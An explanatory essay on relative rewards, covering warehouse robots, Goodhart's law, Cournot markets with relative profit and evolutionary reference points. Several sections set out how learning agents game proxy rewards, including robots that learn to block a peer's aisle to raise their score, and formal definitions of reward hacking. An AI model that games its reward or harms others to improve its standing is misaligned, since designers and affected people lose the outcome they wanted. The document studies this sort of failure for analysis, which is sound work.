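# Rewards that depend on how an agent compares with others, and how they depart from the designer's goal

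## What it means to reward an agent by comparison with others

A relative reward depends on how an agent's result compares with the results of others. Examples include a bonus for the top salesperson in an office and points for beating an opponent at a game. An agent here is anything that acts and whose behavior a reward can shape, such as a person, a firm, an animal, or a computer program that learns. Whoever sets the reward usually wants something other than a ranking, and an agent can sometimes raise its rank without advancing that goal.

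Suppose the owner of a warehouse with two robots scores each robot on the parcels it moves in an hour minus the parcels the other one moves, and a learning program adjusts each robot's behaviour to raise its score. The owner presumably wants parcels moved, regardless of which robot moves them. The subtraction is still reasonable, because a raw count depends on how busy the hour is as well as on how well the robot performs. A slack hour lowers both counts, and the subtraction removes the effect of this common shock, meaning luck that affects every agent together.

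But the score also rises when the other robot moves less. Suppose each robot moves 100 parcels when both keep the aisles clear. One of them then learns to stop across an aisle between trips, so it moves only 90 parcels and the other robot moves 70. Its score rises from 0 to 20, while the warehouse moves 160 parcels instead of 200. Whether a relative reward serves the person who set it depends largely on whether the comparison gives useful information about an agent's performance or lets the agent gain from another's failure.

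### Goal, reward and proxy

The two robots' results, x₁ and x₂, are the numbers of parcels they move. The designer's goal, G, is what the designer wants to happen, whether or not anyone earns a reward for it. In the warehouse, G = x₁ + x₂. An agent's reward, R, is the quantity that someone builds, trains or pays the agent to increase, so the first robot has R₁ = x₁ − x₂. Where R differs from G, R is a proxy. A peer is another agent whose result enters the comparison. A spillover, which economists call an externality, is the effect of one agent's action on another agent's result, such as the 30 fewer parcels a robot moves because its peer is parked in the way.

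When there are several agents, their choices may settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose each robot moves 65 parcels an hour when both obstruct the aisles. Both scores are then back at zero. If one robot went back to keeping clear, it would move 70 parcels to its peer's 90 and score −20. Mutual obstruction is therefore an equilibrium, in which the two robots together move 130 parcels an hour.

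A goal can start out as a preference rather than a number. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) define this preference over possible histories of what an agent observes and does, or over gambles on such histories. They prove that a running sum of rewards can express the preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms, four of which are the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. They also separately consider the case where a designer has the preference and a different agent maximises the reward, as with the owner in the warehouse.

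A gap between goal and reward is not a fault in itself, either. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, simulated a bird that hunts for worms in a small grid of dead-end corridors. The designer's goal was for the bird to eat as many worms as possible. In one version, the bird could not see a worm until it stood on the same square. When rewarded only for eating, it ate about nine worms in a million steps, while a bird that moved at random ate about 6,000. Sorg and colleagues then searched for a better reward and found one that put most of its weight on actions the bird had not taken recently. With that reward, the bird ate about 74,500 worms. The extra term made up for what the bird could not see. In a companion experiment, where the bird could see everything and plan eight steps ahead, the term brought no gain. So we can conclude little from the fact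 that x₁ − x₂ is not the owner's goal without looking at what agents do when they pursue it.

### How a proxy fails

In 1902, French colonial officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, paid for dead rats and later for rat tails alone. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) recount in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that tailless rats then ran about the city, some residents bred rats for the bounty, and the breeders released their rats when the programme ended. This is a common example of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," which goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 work on monetary policy.

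John and colleagues argue that a proxy tends to diverge from its goal when rewards or selection depend on the proxy and the system is complex enough to allow actions that raise the proxy without advancing the goal. They expect divergence to increase with complexity, though they acknowledge that nobody has tested this rigorously. The designer, which they call the regulator, need not be a person or have any awareness. It can be a market or a population of peahens choosing among peacocks.

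*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter account. A policy is a rule that fixes how an agent behaves in each situation. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the expected proxy and lowers the expected true reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the householder. A reward for the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one. A reward for the attic alone does, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. The warehouse score is also hackable, because with the second robot's program fixed, switching the first robot from keeping clear to obstructing raises R₁ from 0 to 20 and lowers G from 200 to 160.

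Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent may mix its actions at random in any proportions, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and trivial ones that rank all policies equally. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that a requirement so rarely met is of little use in practice. Their alternative starts from a base policy, the ordinary behaviour a designer has in mind when choosing a measure. A proxy must correlate with the true reward under that behaviour, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. For instance, average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as people drive as they usually do. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition as the less strict of the two.

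In the warehouse, the result of the correlation test depends on how much each robot's count varies. The covariance of the score, x₁ − x₂, with the total, x₁ + x₂, is the variance of x₁ minus the variance of x₂. If the two counts vary equally from hour to hour, the covariance is zero, so the score is uncorrelated with the total even before anyone optimises anything. It can still be a good measure of one robot. If only the first robot's count varies, the correlation is perfect.

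A count of parcels also omits things, such as how many arrive broken. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that an optimised agent will always put too little effort into whatever its evaluation does not cover, and that no patch removes the problem. Their proof borrows from the economics of employees with several tasks. It assumes a fixed budget of effort, an agent that gives measured qualities extra weight, and a separate effort for each quality. The last assumption rules out work in which the same effort improves both care and speed, so "always" is too strong outside the model.

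Several agents sharing a system can fail in ways that a lone agent cannot. The forum post *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* tentatively lists five such failures, some of which require no hostility. One agent can change the system in a way that disrupts another's measure, or two agents with compatible goals can get in each other's way. An agent gains from such an accident to its peer if its reward is relative, but not if its reward is absolute, meaning that it depends only on the agent's own result.

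### Four forms of relative reward

A reward is relative if another agent's improvement never raises it and at least sometimes lowers it while one's own result stays the same. Some relative rewards fall smoothly as a peer improves, and others fall only when the peer crosses a threshold. The condition that one's own result stays the same excludes spillovers, such as when a robot rewarded only for its own output loses reward because a peer blocks the aisle and its output drops.

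The reference point is the level a result is compared with. Let m be the average result of agent i's peers. In the table, a robot moves 120 parcels in both columns of numbers, while its two peers improve.

| Form | Reward of agent i | Peers move 100 and 80 (m = 90) | Peers move 140 and 110 (m = 125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the peers' average | Rᵢ = xᵢ − αm | 30, with α = 1 | −5 |
| Ratio to the peers' average | Rᵢ = xᵢ / m | 1.33 | 0.96 |
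| Rank, or win and loss | Rᵢ = prize for place kᵢ, where kᵢ = 1 + the number of peers ahead | prize for first place | prize for second place |
| Pass mark at the peers' level | Rᵢ = 1 if xᵢ ≥ m, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the difference form, the comparison weight α multiplies the others' average before the subtraction. At α = 0 the reward is absolute. The agents' rewards sum to (1 − α) times the sum of their results, so at α = 1 they always add up to zero, whatever the agents achieve. Rewards with a fixed total are zero-sum, since one agent's gain is another's loss. The weight can exceed 1. In *Competitive Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Counterfactual Thinking* (2019), each learning program receives (1 − w) times its own reward minus w times the others' average. Dividing by 1 − w gives α = w/(1 − w), which is 1 when w is 0.5 and 4 when w is 0.8.

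A ratio reward depends on the proportional lead, so a lead of ten parcels counts for more in a slow hour than in a busy one. A rank reward ignores the size of the lead. The simplest case has two players, as in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), where programs learn the video game Pong and each ball past the opponent gives the scorer +1 and the other player −1. Economists have written a lot about prizes for rank, mostly about what contestants do to win them.

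The pass mark resembles a rank reward but does not fix the number of winners. If nine of ten robots each move 100 parcels and the tenth moves 50, all nine pass. Designers also combine these forms. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Liquidation Strategy Analysis* (2019), where two programs learn to sell off shares, the higher scorer keeps its own reward and the lower scorer receives its own reward minus the winner's.

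### Cases at the border

A robot that earns a bonus for beating its own count from the previous week is compared only with its own past result. The formula includes no other agent's result, so the reward is not relative in the sense used here. A bad week does, however, make the next week's bonus easier to earn.

A frozen opponent is harder to classify, because either its result or only its program may be fixed. Suppose the owner records what a second robot moved last month and subtracts that figure, c, from each new count. The reward is then xᵢ − c, an absolute reward minus a constant, and nobody can change the comparison. If the owner instead freezes the second robot's program and leaves the machine running in the same aisles, it stops learning, but its count still drops when something blocks its way. That count enters the reward, so the comparison can still change. This matters for anyone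 who hopes to use frozen opponents as a remedy.

Grading on a curve is relative. If the top tenth of a class gets the top grade, a student whose work is unchanged can lose that grade because others improved. If the whole class finds the same easy way to raise its marks, the grades stay the same and each one requires a higher mark. John and colleagues call this inflation, and regard it as the natural consequence wherever performance on a proxy is judged on a relative scale. They add that a proxy can stay informative while it inflates. For example, if every mark rises by ten points, the students' ranking doesn't change.

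Market share is already relative, so a designer doesn't need to add a comparison. With n sellers, a firm's share is its sales divided by everyone's sales. If q is the ratio of its sales to its rivals' average, the share is q/(q + n − 1), so share is the ratio form on another scale. A firm can sell more than it did last year and still lose share. Shares are zero-sum because they always add up to one, even though total sales can grow or shrink.

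### Designers, agents and outsiders

A claim that a relative reward causes harm should specify who is harmed. Three parties can have a stake in the reward: the designer who sets it, the agents who compete for it, and outsiders whom the agents' actions affect. If two shops compete for market share by cutting prices, both may end up poorer while their customers, who are outsiders, benefit. If the shops agree to stop, they gain, but their customers pay more. Someone who considered only the shops would judge the price war harmful and the agreement beneficial, when the reverse is true for the customers.

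The parties can overlap. In Hanoi the officials were the designer, the rat catchers were the agents, and the residents had to live with the rats, but once the officials opened the bounty to the general population, some residents became agents too. The roles are more distinct in university ratings. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb in the ratings. The universities gained, at least while their rivals did not do the same. Those who compile the ratings presumably wanted a measure of quality and got a worse one, and the rejected applicants were not competing in the ratings.

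Agents may share the designer's goal and still fail to serve it. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) simulates competitors who care about a common purpose, as scientists may care about sound research, but whose success depends on a proxy such as publications. Caring about the purpose limited their drift towards the proxy, but competition could still undermine their ability to act on that motivation, a condition Braganza calls lock-in. The simulation shows that bad results don't prove bad motives, though it doesn't measure how common such cases are.

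A zero-sum reward also doesn't make the whole situation zero-sum, because only the agents' rewards have a fixed total. The two robots' scores add up to zero whether the owner's customers get 200 parcels an hour or 130.

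## When a comparison changes what an agent does

Subtracting the other agents' average result from an agent's reward changes that agent's behaviour only if it can affect the average. The two warehouse robots block each other's aisles because each can lower the other's count. If they worked in separate buildings, the same score would not change how either one drives.

### The spillover condition

Economists usually write π for an agent's result, since it is often a profit, and u for its reward. Let agent i choose an action aᵢ, such as a speed or a quantity to produce, and receive

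uᵢ = πᵢ − α × (average π of the other agents).

The best action depends on how uᵢ responds to a small change in aᵢ while everyone else's action stays fixed. Differentiating gives

∂uᵢ/∂aᵢ = ∂πᵢ/∂aᵢ − α × (average of ∂πⱼ/∂aᵢ over the other agents j).

An absolute reward would leave only ∂πᵢ/∂aᵢ. The comparison adds −α times the agent's average spillover on the others.

If there are no spillovers, the added term is zero for every α, and the best action is the same as under an absolute reward. A salesperson whose calls neither win nor lose customers for colleagues should make the same calls at α = 1 as at α = 0. The comparison then only gives information about the salesperson's own performance, by removing common shocks at α = 1.

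If the action harms the others, the added term is positive, and the agent will give up to α units of its own result to lower the others' average by one unit. At α = 1 this is spite in the sense of the biologist William Hamilton, "the willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more". *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) quotes this wording from a 2003 paper by Morgan and Steglitz and describes how they modelled milder cases by subtracting a fraction of the other player's payoff from each player's own. They called that fraction the degree of spite, and for two players it is the comparison weight.

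In the warehouse, a robot that starts obstructing while its peer keeps clear lowers its own count by 10 parcels and its peer's by 30. If α is the fraction of the peer's count subtracted from its reward, that reward changes by −10 + 30α, which is positive when α exceeds 1/3. If the owner had subtracted a quarter of the other robot's count instead of all of it, neither robot would have had a reason to start obstructing.

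The same term discourages help. Suppose a robot could show its peer a shortcut worth 10 parcels an hour without reducing its own output. Its reward would fall by 10α, so it does better to withhold the shortcut whenever α is positive. The term also discourages contributions to benefits that both agents share. In *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010) study two-player games in which each player's reward is its own payoff minus the other's, which is the case α = 1. One example is a public good that benefits both players equally but imposes a cost on whoever contributes. The equal benefits cancel, leaving only the difference in costs, so each player does best to contribute nothing, however valuable the good is. With a smaller α, a contribution that costs c and gives each player b raises the contributor's reward if α is below 1 − c/b.

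In another example, two players each choose A or B. If both choose A they get 4 each, and if both choose B they get nothing. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 1 and the one who chose B gets 2. With an absolute reward, A is better whatever the other player does. But a player who switches to B while the other stays with A loses 2, and the other loses 3. At α = 1 switching gives a higher reward, so both players choose B and end up with nothing instead of 4 each.

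### Two firms in one market

A market gives the agents a range of actions instead of two, and it brings in outsiders. Suppose two firms make the same product and each decides how much to produce. Economists call this a Cournot duopoly. The price is 100 − q₁ − q₂, where q₁ and q₂ are the two outputs, so each extra unit from either firm lowers the price for both. Each unit costs 10 to make. Firm 1's profit is then

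π₁ = (90 − q₁ − q₂)q₁,

and its reward is π₁ − απ₂. In *Relative Performance and R&D Competition*, Matsumura, Matsushima and Cato (2009) solve a general version of this model.

When firm 1 raises its output slightly, its own profit changes at the rate 90 − 2q₁ − q₂. Firm 2's profit changes at the rate −q₂, because firm 2 sells q₂ units at the lower price. Firm 1 therefore does best where

90 − 2q₁ − q₂ + αq₂ = 0.

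The firms are alike, so in equilibrium each produces q = 90/(3 − α). The table also lists the buyers' surplus, which is what buyers were willing to pay minus what they do pay, and the total surplus, which is the buyers' surplus plus both firms' profits.

| α | Output per firm | Price | Profit per firm | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 22.5 | 55 | 1,012.5 | 1,012.5 | 3,037.5 |
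| 0 | 30 | 40 | 900 | 1,800 | 3,600 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 28 | 648 | 2,592 | 3,888 |
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 4,050 | 4,050 |

Output rises with α because each firm's reward goes up when the other loses profit. At α = 0 both firms produce 30. If firm 1 makes 31, the price falls from 40 to 39, firm 1's profit falls from 900 to 899, and firm 2's falls from 900 to 870. A firm rewarded only for its own profit wouldn't make the extra unit. At α = 0.5, firm 1's reward falls by 1 for its own lost profit and rises by 15, half of firm 2's loss, for a net gain of 14. Firm 2 has the same incentive, and when both firms produce more, both lose profit.

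At α = −1, each firm's reward is the joint profit, as if one owner held both firms. The condition then determines only total output, which is 45, and the table shows that total split evenly between the firms. Matsumura and colleagues restrict α to values strictly between −1 and 1, which excludes this case.

### The same outcome under different goals

Someone who owns both firms and wants to maximize joint profit would choose α = −1 and consider α = 1 the worst row of the table. A difference reward, which pays each firm what its own output adds to the joint profit, would give the firms the same incentive as α = −1. A competition authority that wants the largest total surplus would choose α = 1, where the price equals the cost of a unit.

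Buyers who care only about their own surplus would want to raise α further. At α = 1.2, each firm makes 50 units and the price falls to zero. Each firm loses 500, but neither wants to shut down, because doing so would give its rival a profit of 2,000 and reduce its own reward from 100 to −2,400. The buyers' surplus rises to 5,000, but total surplus falls to 4,000 because the last ten units cost more to make than they are worth to buyers.

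In the warehouse, a comparison that rewards blocking benefits nobody outside the contest. When one robot blocks an aisle, the other moves fewer parcels and customers receive fewer deliveries. The spillover condition predicts which way a comparison pushes the agents, but whether that push is welcome depends on how the same actions affect everyone else the designer cares about.

The good result for total surplus at α = 1 also takes the unit cost of 10 as given and ignores fixed costs. If each firm had to pay 100 to stay open, each would lose 100 at α = 1 and might leave the market. Matsumura and colleagues let firms spend on research that lowers their unit cost before they choose outputs. They find that research spending falls as α rises to 1/3 and then increases. A firm that produces more saves more from each cut in unit cost, which gives it more reason to do research. Research also benefits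 a firm by leading its rival to produce less, but this effect weakens as the rival cares more about relative profit.

The dip is small. By their formula, a firm's gain from a given small cut in unit cost is less than 2% lower at α = 1/3 than at α = 0. When α is close to 1, the gain is about 12% higher than at α = 0. For α between 0 and 1, the firms still do less research than would maximise total surplus. If they instead choose their research together to maximise joint profit, they do steadily less research as α rises, because competition in the market leaves them less and less profit to protect.

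### More than two agents

With n identical firms, each subtracts α times the average profit of its n − 1 rivals. One extra unit from firm i lowers every rival's profit by that rival's output, q. The average of n − 1 losses of q is still q, so the comparison adds αq to the incentive, just as it did with one rival. The equilibrium output is

q = 90/(n + 1 − α).

At α = 1, each of the n firms produces 90/n. Total output is therefore 90, the price is 10 and profit is zero for any number of firms.

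Comparing an agent with many others weakens its incentive to harm a single rival, but not its incentive to harm all of them at once. Suppose a warehouse has ten robots, and one of them can block a peer's aisle, losing 10 parcels itself and making the peer lose 30. The peers' average falls by only 30/9, or about 3.3 parcels, so at α = 1 the blocking robot's reward falls. But if the robot parks in front of the loading door that all ten use, again losing 10 parcels, and each of the nine others loses 30, their average falls by the full 30. The blocking robot's reward rises by 20, while the warehouse loses 280 parcels. A firm that raises its output also affects all its rivals at once, because it lowers the price at which they all sell.

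In the market, adding firms does reduce the effect of the comparison, but for a different reason. Ten firms with absolute rewards already produce 81.8 units in total and sell at about 18, so raising α to 1 adds only 8.2 units, compared with 30 when there are two firms.

The result doesn't depend much on which rivals a firm compares itself with or on whether firms set outputs or prices. Matsumura and colleagues report identical results in their model whether a firm compares itself with its rivals' average, with the most profitable rival or with one particular rival. *Free Entry Oligopoly, Cournot, Bertrand and Relative Profit Maximization* (Satoh and Tanaka, 2014) studies firms that sell somewhat different products and can enter the market freely. Subtracting the others' average profit from a firm's own lowers the equilibrium price there too, whether firms set outputs or prices.

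The effect of the weight depends on whether it applies to the rivals' average or to their sum. *Competition and Privatization Policy* (Matsumura and Okamura, 2009) applies it to the sum, so n firms reach the perfectly competitive outcome at a weight of 1/(n − 1), which is equivalent to α = 1 on the average. A designer who fixes the weight on the sum therefore strengthens the comparison whenever another agent joins. In the market above, two firms with a weight of 0.4 would each earn about 719. With four firms, the same weight is equivalent to α = 1.2, and each would lose about 112.

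Some designers subtract the average of the whole group, including the agent itself. At α = 1, this shrinks the reward to (n − 1)/n of what it would be if the agent were left out, but the best action stays the same. At positive weights below 1, it also weakens the comparison, because part of what the designer subtracts is the agent's own result. The effective weight is α(n − 1)/(n − α). With two agents and α = 0.5, the agent receives 0.75 of its own result minus 0.25 of the other's, which is a comparison weight of 1/3. With ten agents and the same α, the effective weight is 0.47, so including the agent in the average makes little difference in a large group.

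### What the argument assumes

The conclusion that a heavier comparison weight makes the agents worse off, measured by their own results, rests on four assumptions:

1. The agents choose at the same time, and only once.
2. Each agent knows how its action affects the others, or learns it.
3. The agents settle in an equilibrium that is stable, so that a small departure does not give them reason to move further away.
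4. The reward falls by the same amount for every unit by which the others' average rises.

Each of them can fail, and the consequences differ.

### Choosing in turn, or again and again

Suppose firm 1 chooses its output first and firm 2 sees it before choosing. With absolute rewards, firm 1 produces 45 and firm 2 produces 22.5, a total of 67.5, compared with 60 when they choose at the same time. At α = 0.5, the outputs are 40 and 35, a total of 75 compared with 72. At α = 1, both firms produce 45, the same as when they choose at the same time.

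The reason is that the difference between the two profits splits into separate parts:

π₁ − π₂ = (90q₁ − q₁²) − (90q₂ − q₂²).

Firm 1 controls only the part of the difference that depends on q₁, and that part is largest at q₁ = 45 whatever firm 2 does. Duersch and colleagues prove that whenever the difference splits in this way, each player has an action that is best whatever the other does. The difference splits this way in many textbook games, including their public-good game and a simple arms race. In this market, the order of moves therefore matters less as α rises, and it doesn't matter at α = 1.

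Firms that compete repeatedly might agree to restrict output, since each can later punish the other for cheating. A comparison makes such agreements harder to keep, according to Matsumura and Matsushima, in a paper whose abstract Sokol posted for Competition Policy International. In the extreme case, α = 1, both firms' rewards are zero whether they produce 22.5 each or 45 each. Neither has anything to lose by breaking the agreement, and the first to break it gains. Repeated competition therefore doesn't help two firms escape the α = 1 outcome, which hurts their owners but benefits their customers.

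### Spillovers the agent doesn't know about

The derivation uses the agent's true effect on the others, but the agent can act only on the effect it has learned or been built to expect. If each firm believes its output doesn't affect its rival's profit, both produce 30 at every α. If each believes the effect is half its true size, a weight of 1 works like a weight of 0.5, and each produces 36. An agent that overestimates the harm it does behaves as if the weight were larger than it is.

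Keeping agents from discovering how they can hurt one another is a weak safeguard if they learn by trial and error, because they don't need to understand how their actions affect the others. A robot that happens to stop in an aisle and then scores better will tend to stop there again. The safeguard works best when the effect is so small compared with ordinary luck that even many trials would not reveal it.

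### Unstable equilibria

More comparison can leave the agents better off, as the two robots illustrate. If a robot's peer is already obstructing, obstructing back means 5 fewer parcels for the robot and 25 fewer for the peer, so it raises the robot's reward when α is above 1/5. Starting a blockade raises its reward only when α is above 1/3. Between those weights, clear aisles and blocked aisles are both equilibria, and which one the robots are in depends on where they started. An owner who sees a blockade at α = 1 and cuts the weight to 0.3 may find that the blockade continues.

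There is also an equilibrium between these two, in which each robot obstructs at random just often enough to make the other indifferent between obstructing and keeping clear. Raising the comparison weight α from 0.25 to 0.3 reduces how often each robot obstructs in this equilibrium from two thirds of the time to two sevenths, and increases the average number of parcels each moves from about 76 an hour to about 89. But robots are unlikely to stay there. If one obstructs slightly more often than the equilibrium requires, the other does best to obstruct always, and if slightly less often, to keep clear always.

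Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, proves that this connection between instability and perverse effects holds generally in symmetric games, where every agent has the same options and payoffs. In his model, each player adds r times the others' payoffs to its own, so for two players r is −α. If r rises gradually and the equilibrium moves with it, the players' own payoffs rise at a stable equilibrium and fall at one he calls "definitely unstable". Increasing the comparison weight lowers r, so it lowers the players' own payoffs at a stable equilibrium and raises them at a definitely unstable one.

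Milchtaich gives a stability test for two agents who each choose a number, such as an output. The test uses a curve that plots one agent's best choice against the other's choice. The equilibrium is stable if the curve's slope is less than 1 where the two choices are equal, and definitely unstable if the slope there is more than 1. In the market above, firm 1's best output is (90 − (1 − α)q₂)/2, so the slope is −(1 − α)/2 and the equilibrium is stable at every weight in the table. Milchtaich also shows that mutual spite can never raise profits in a symmetric Cournot duopoly if total revenue is a concave function of total output, meaning that each further unit adds less revenue than the one before. This market meets that condition because its total revenue is 100Q − Q², where Q is total output.

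His counterexample is a market with a differently shaped demand curve and two equilibria. One has low output and high profits, and the other, which is unstable, has high output and low profits. Mild mutual spite lowers profits at the first equilibrium and raises them at the second.

Milchtaich analyzes asymmetric games only partially, and his notion of stability concerns the players' incentives rather than any particular learning process. He shows that altruism can make everyone worse off even at an equilibrium that is stable under the replicator dynamics, a standard model in which strategies that do better than average spread. So we can't conclude that altruism would help a group of learning agents just because their behavior has settled down.

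### Comparisons that are not linear

The rate at which a reward falls as the others improve can also vary. When the reward is the ratio of an agent's result to its peers' average, the agent weighs small changes as it would under a difference reward with α equal to that ratio. A robot that moves 120 parcels while its peers average 90 behaves as if α were 1.33. If the peers average 125, it behaves as if α were 0.96. The further ahead an agent is, the more of its own output it will give up to lower its peers' average by one parcel.

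If an agent can't affect its peers' results and knows what each action will produce, a reward based on the ratio of its result to their average still favors the action with the highest result, because their average is fixed. But if the reward is a prize for rank and results depend partly on luck, an agent that has fallen behind may prefer a gamble that lowers its average result, even if it can't affect anyone else's.

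## Why evolution would build comparison into motivation

People care about how they compare with others as well as about how much they have. This is puzzling if natural selection shaped what they find rewarding, because how well a forager feeds her children depends on how much fruit she brings home, not on whether she gathers more than her neighbours. Being ahead of others sometimes improves reproductive success directly, as when animals compete for a few mates. But comparison could also have evolved where only absolute results matter, because it can make a reward more accurate.

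### Natural selection as the designer

In economics, a principal wants a result and sets the reward for an agent who acts on the principal's behalf. For example, the owner of a firm sets the pay scheme for a manager who knows more about its daily business. In the biological version, natural selection is the principal, or designer. The designer's goal is fitness, roughly the number of surviving descendants, and the agent's reward is the pleasure or satisfaction that guides its choices.

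*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) models a principal who fixes an agent's reward. The agent then observes local conditions and takes the action with the highest expected reward, which affects its fitness. The principal is a stand-in for natural selection, in which individuals with different rewards leave different numbers of descendants. The model skips that process and goes straight to the reward that would eventually win out.

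Selection works too slowly to fix the right action for every time and place, so an animal does better if it can choose for itself using what it sees, such as where the fruit is. But rewarding it only for offspring would guide it badly, because it has too few of them to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example with two options. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, and option B yields two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. An individual who tries each once, keeps the better one and tosses a coin after a tie will settle on B a third of the time, so the option it settles on yields 1.56 offspring on average. An individual born with a preference for A always chooses A, which yields 1.67 on average.

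Rayo and Robson show that fitness would be the best reward if the agent knew everything that selection has had the chance to build in. When the agent lacks some of that information and the reward can't adjust to local conditions, the best reward also depends directly on the agent's actions. Similarly, rewarding the bird for trying new things led it to eat more worms than rewarding it for eating worms would have.

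### A reward with a limited range

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, use this framework to explain why satisfaction depends on a reference point. Rayo and Becker (2005) had already presented the model in a draft with the same title. A forager chooses an action, and the amount of fruit she collects, y, depends on her choice and on luck. The quality of her choice, e, runs from 0 for the worst available action to 1 for the best. We can call e effort, although better choices are no more burdensome to her in the model. The principal wants y to be as large as possible.

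After the forager collects the fruit, she feels a reward between 0 and 1. The bounds represent the limited range of signals a brain can produce. She ranks actions by their expected reward, but she can't tell two actions apart if their expected rewards differ by no more than a small amount, ε, so she picks at random among the actions that seem as good as the best.

The two limits cause a problem only in combination. If the reward had no bounds, it could rise so steeply with each fruit that she noticed every difference. If her perception were perfect, any reward that rises with y would rank her actions correctly, however narrow its range. With both limits, a reward that rises gently everywhere uses most of its range on amounts of fruit she will rarely collect. Robson and Robalino compare the problem to choosing the range on a voltmeter. The needle barely moves if the range is too high and hits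 the stop if it is too low.

Rayo and Becker prove that the best reward in this model is 1 if y reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. The expected rewards of the best choice and a slightly worse one should differ as much as possible, so that the forager doesn't confuse the two. The reward should therefore be 1 for every amount of fruit that is more likely after the best choice, and 0 for every amount that is more likely after the worse one. Rayo and Becker assume that luck follows a distribution with one peak, such as the normal distribution, so the likelihood curves for the two choices cross only once, at the threshold. As ε shrinks, the threshold approaches the expected output of the best choice, which is the reference point.

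Suppose luck is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and ε is 0.01. At full effort, the forager reaches the reference point half the time. If her effort drops by a small d, her chance of reaching it falls by about 0.4d, because the normal curve is about 0.4 high at its peak. She therefore overlooks drops in effort up to about 0.025. If the reward instead rose in a straight line from 0 at three standard deviations below the expected output to 1 at three above, the same drop would lower it by only about d/6, and she would overlook drops up to 0.06.

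The position of the threshold matters even more. If conditions improve so that every choice yields 3 more units of fruit, but the threshold stays the same, she gets the full reward almost every time. She could then reduce her effort by 0.72 before noticing a difference. If every choice yields 3 units less, she reaches the threshold about once in 740 attempts at full effort. Reducing her effort to zero would then lower her expected reward by less than 0.01, so all her choices would seem equally good.

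A reward that is always 0 or 1 is unrealistic, but the single step results from simplifying assumptions. Rayo and Becker get a smooth S-shaped reward when strong feelings carry a biological penalty. Robson and Robalino allow several steps, each at a threshold, and ask where the thresholds should go so that an agent choosing between two random outcomes makes the fewest mistakes. The best thresholds divide the outcomes into equally likely bands. A single threshold at the median leaves a 25% chance of picking the worse outcome, and using nine at the deciles reduces that to 5%. As the number of thresholds grows, the reward for an outcome approaches its percentile among all the outcomes the agent is likely to meet, rather than among other people's results.

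### Why the peers' average helps

Other people enter Rayo and Becker's model when foragers share a source of luck, such as the weather. Each forager's output is then

y = e + s + z,

where s is the shared luck and z is the forager's own. If the population is large and everyone makes the best choice, the average output is 1 + s, because the individual luck averages out. Subtracting this average from a forager's output leaves e − 1 + z. The shared luck is gone, and the best reference point for y is the peers' average. The reward is a pass mark at the peers' level, even though the principal cares only about absolute output.

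The size of the gain depends on how much luck is shared. Suppose the shared luck s has a standard deviation of 10 and each forager's own luck z has a standard deviation of 1, both normal and independent, with ε still 0.01. If a forager's reward depends only on her own output, her total luck has a standard deviation of √101, or about 10.05. Her expected reward falls by 0.4d/10.05 when her effort falls by d, so she overlooks losses up to about 0.25, a quarter of the whole range. If her reward depends on her output minus the peers' average, only her own luck remains and she overlooks losses up to about 0.025. The comparison makes her reward about ten times as sensitive to effort without changing which action is best.

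Economists use the same argument for relative pay in firms, except that an employer typically has to motivate people who dislike effort, whereas Rayo and Becker's forager would gladly make the best choice if she could recognise it.

The table extends the calculation to other groups, with a single-step reward at the expected level in each case.

| What the reward compares | Standard deviation of the remaining luck | Largest effort loss the agent overlooks |
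|---|---|---|
| Own output with a fixed level | 10.05 | 0.25 |
| Own output with the average of a very large group that shares s | 1 | 0.025 |
| Own output with the average of ten peers who share s | 1.05 | 0.026 |
| Own output with that of one peer who shares s | 1.41 | 0.035 |
| Own output with the average of a very large group that has its own, unrelated shared luck of the same size | 14.2 | 0.36 |

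Even one peer gives most of the benefit when shared luck is this large. When it is smaller, subtracting a peer's whole result can add as much noise as it removes. With m peers and own luck of standard deviation 1, the comparison weight that leaves the least noise is

α = S² / (S² + 1/m),

where S is the standard deviation of the shared luck. With S = 10 and one peer, the best weight is 0.99. With S = 1 and one peer, it is 0.5, and a weight of 1 is no better than making no comparison at all. Rayo and Becker's weight of exactly 1 comes from assuming a population so large that individual luck vanishes from the average.

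### Habits and comparisons of changes

Some luck lasts, as when a forager learns the best route to a distant grove and does well for many seasons. Rayo and Becker first leave peers out and assume that each period's luck is last period's luck plus a new shock. The best forecast of this period's output is then last period's output, which becomes the reference point. The forager gets used to whatever she had before, and only the new shock makes her happy or unhappy. If luck fades at a different rate, the reference point becomes a weighted average of past outputs and the output expected from full effort.

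When own luck lasts and there is also shared luck, the reference point combines habit with peer comparison. Writing ȳ for the average output and t for the period, it is

ŷₜ = yₜ₋₁ + ȳₜ − ȳₜ₋₁.

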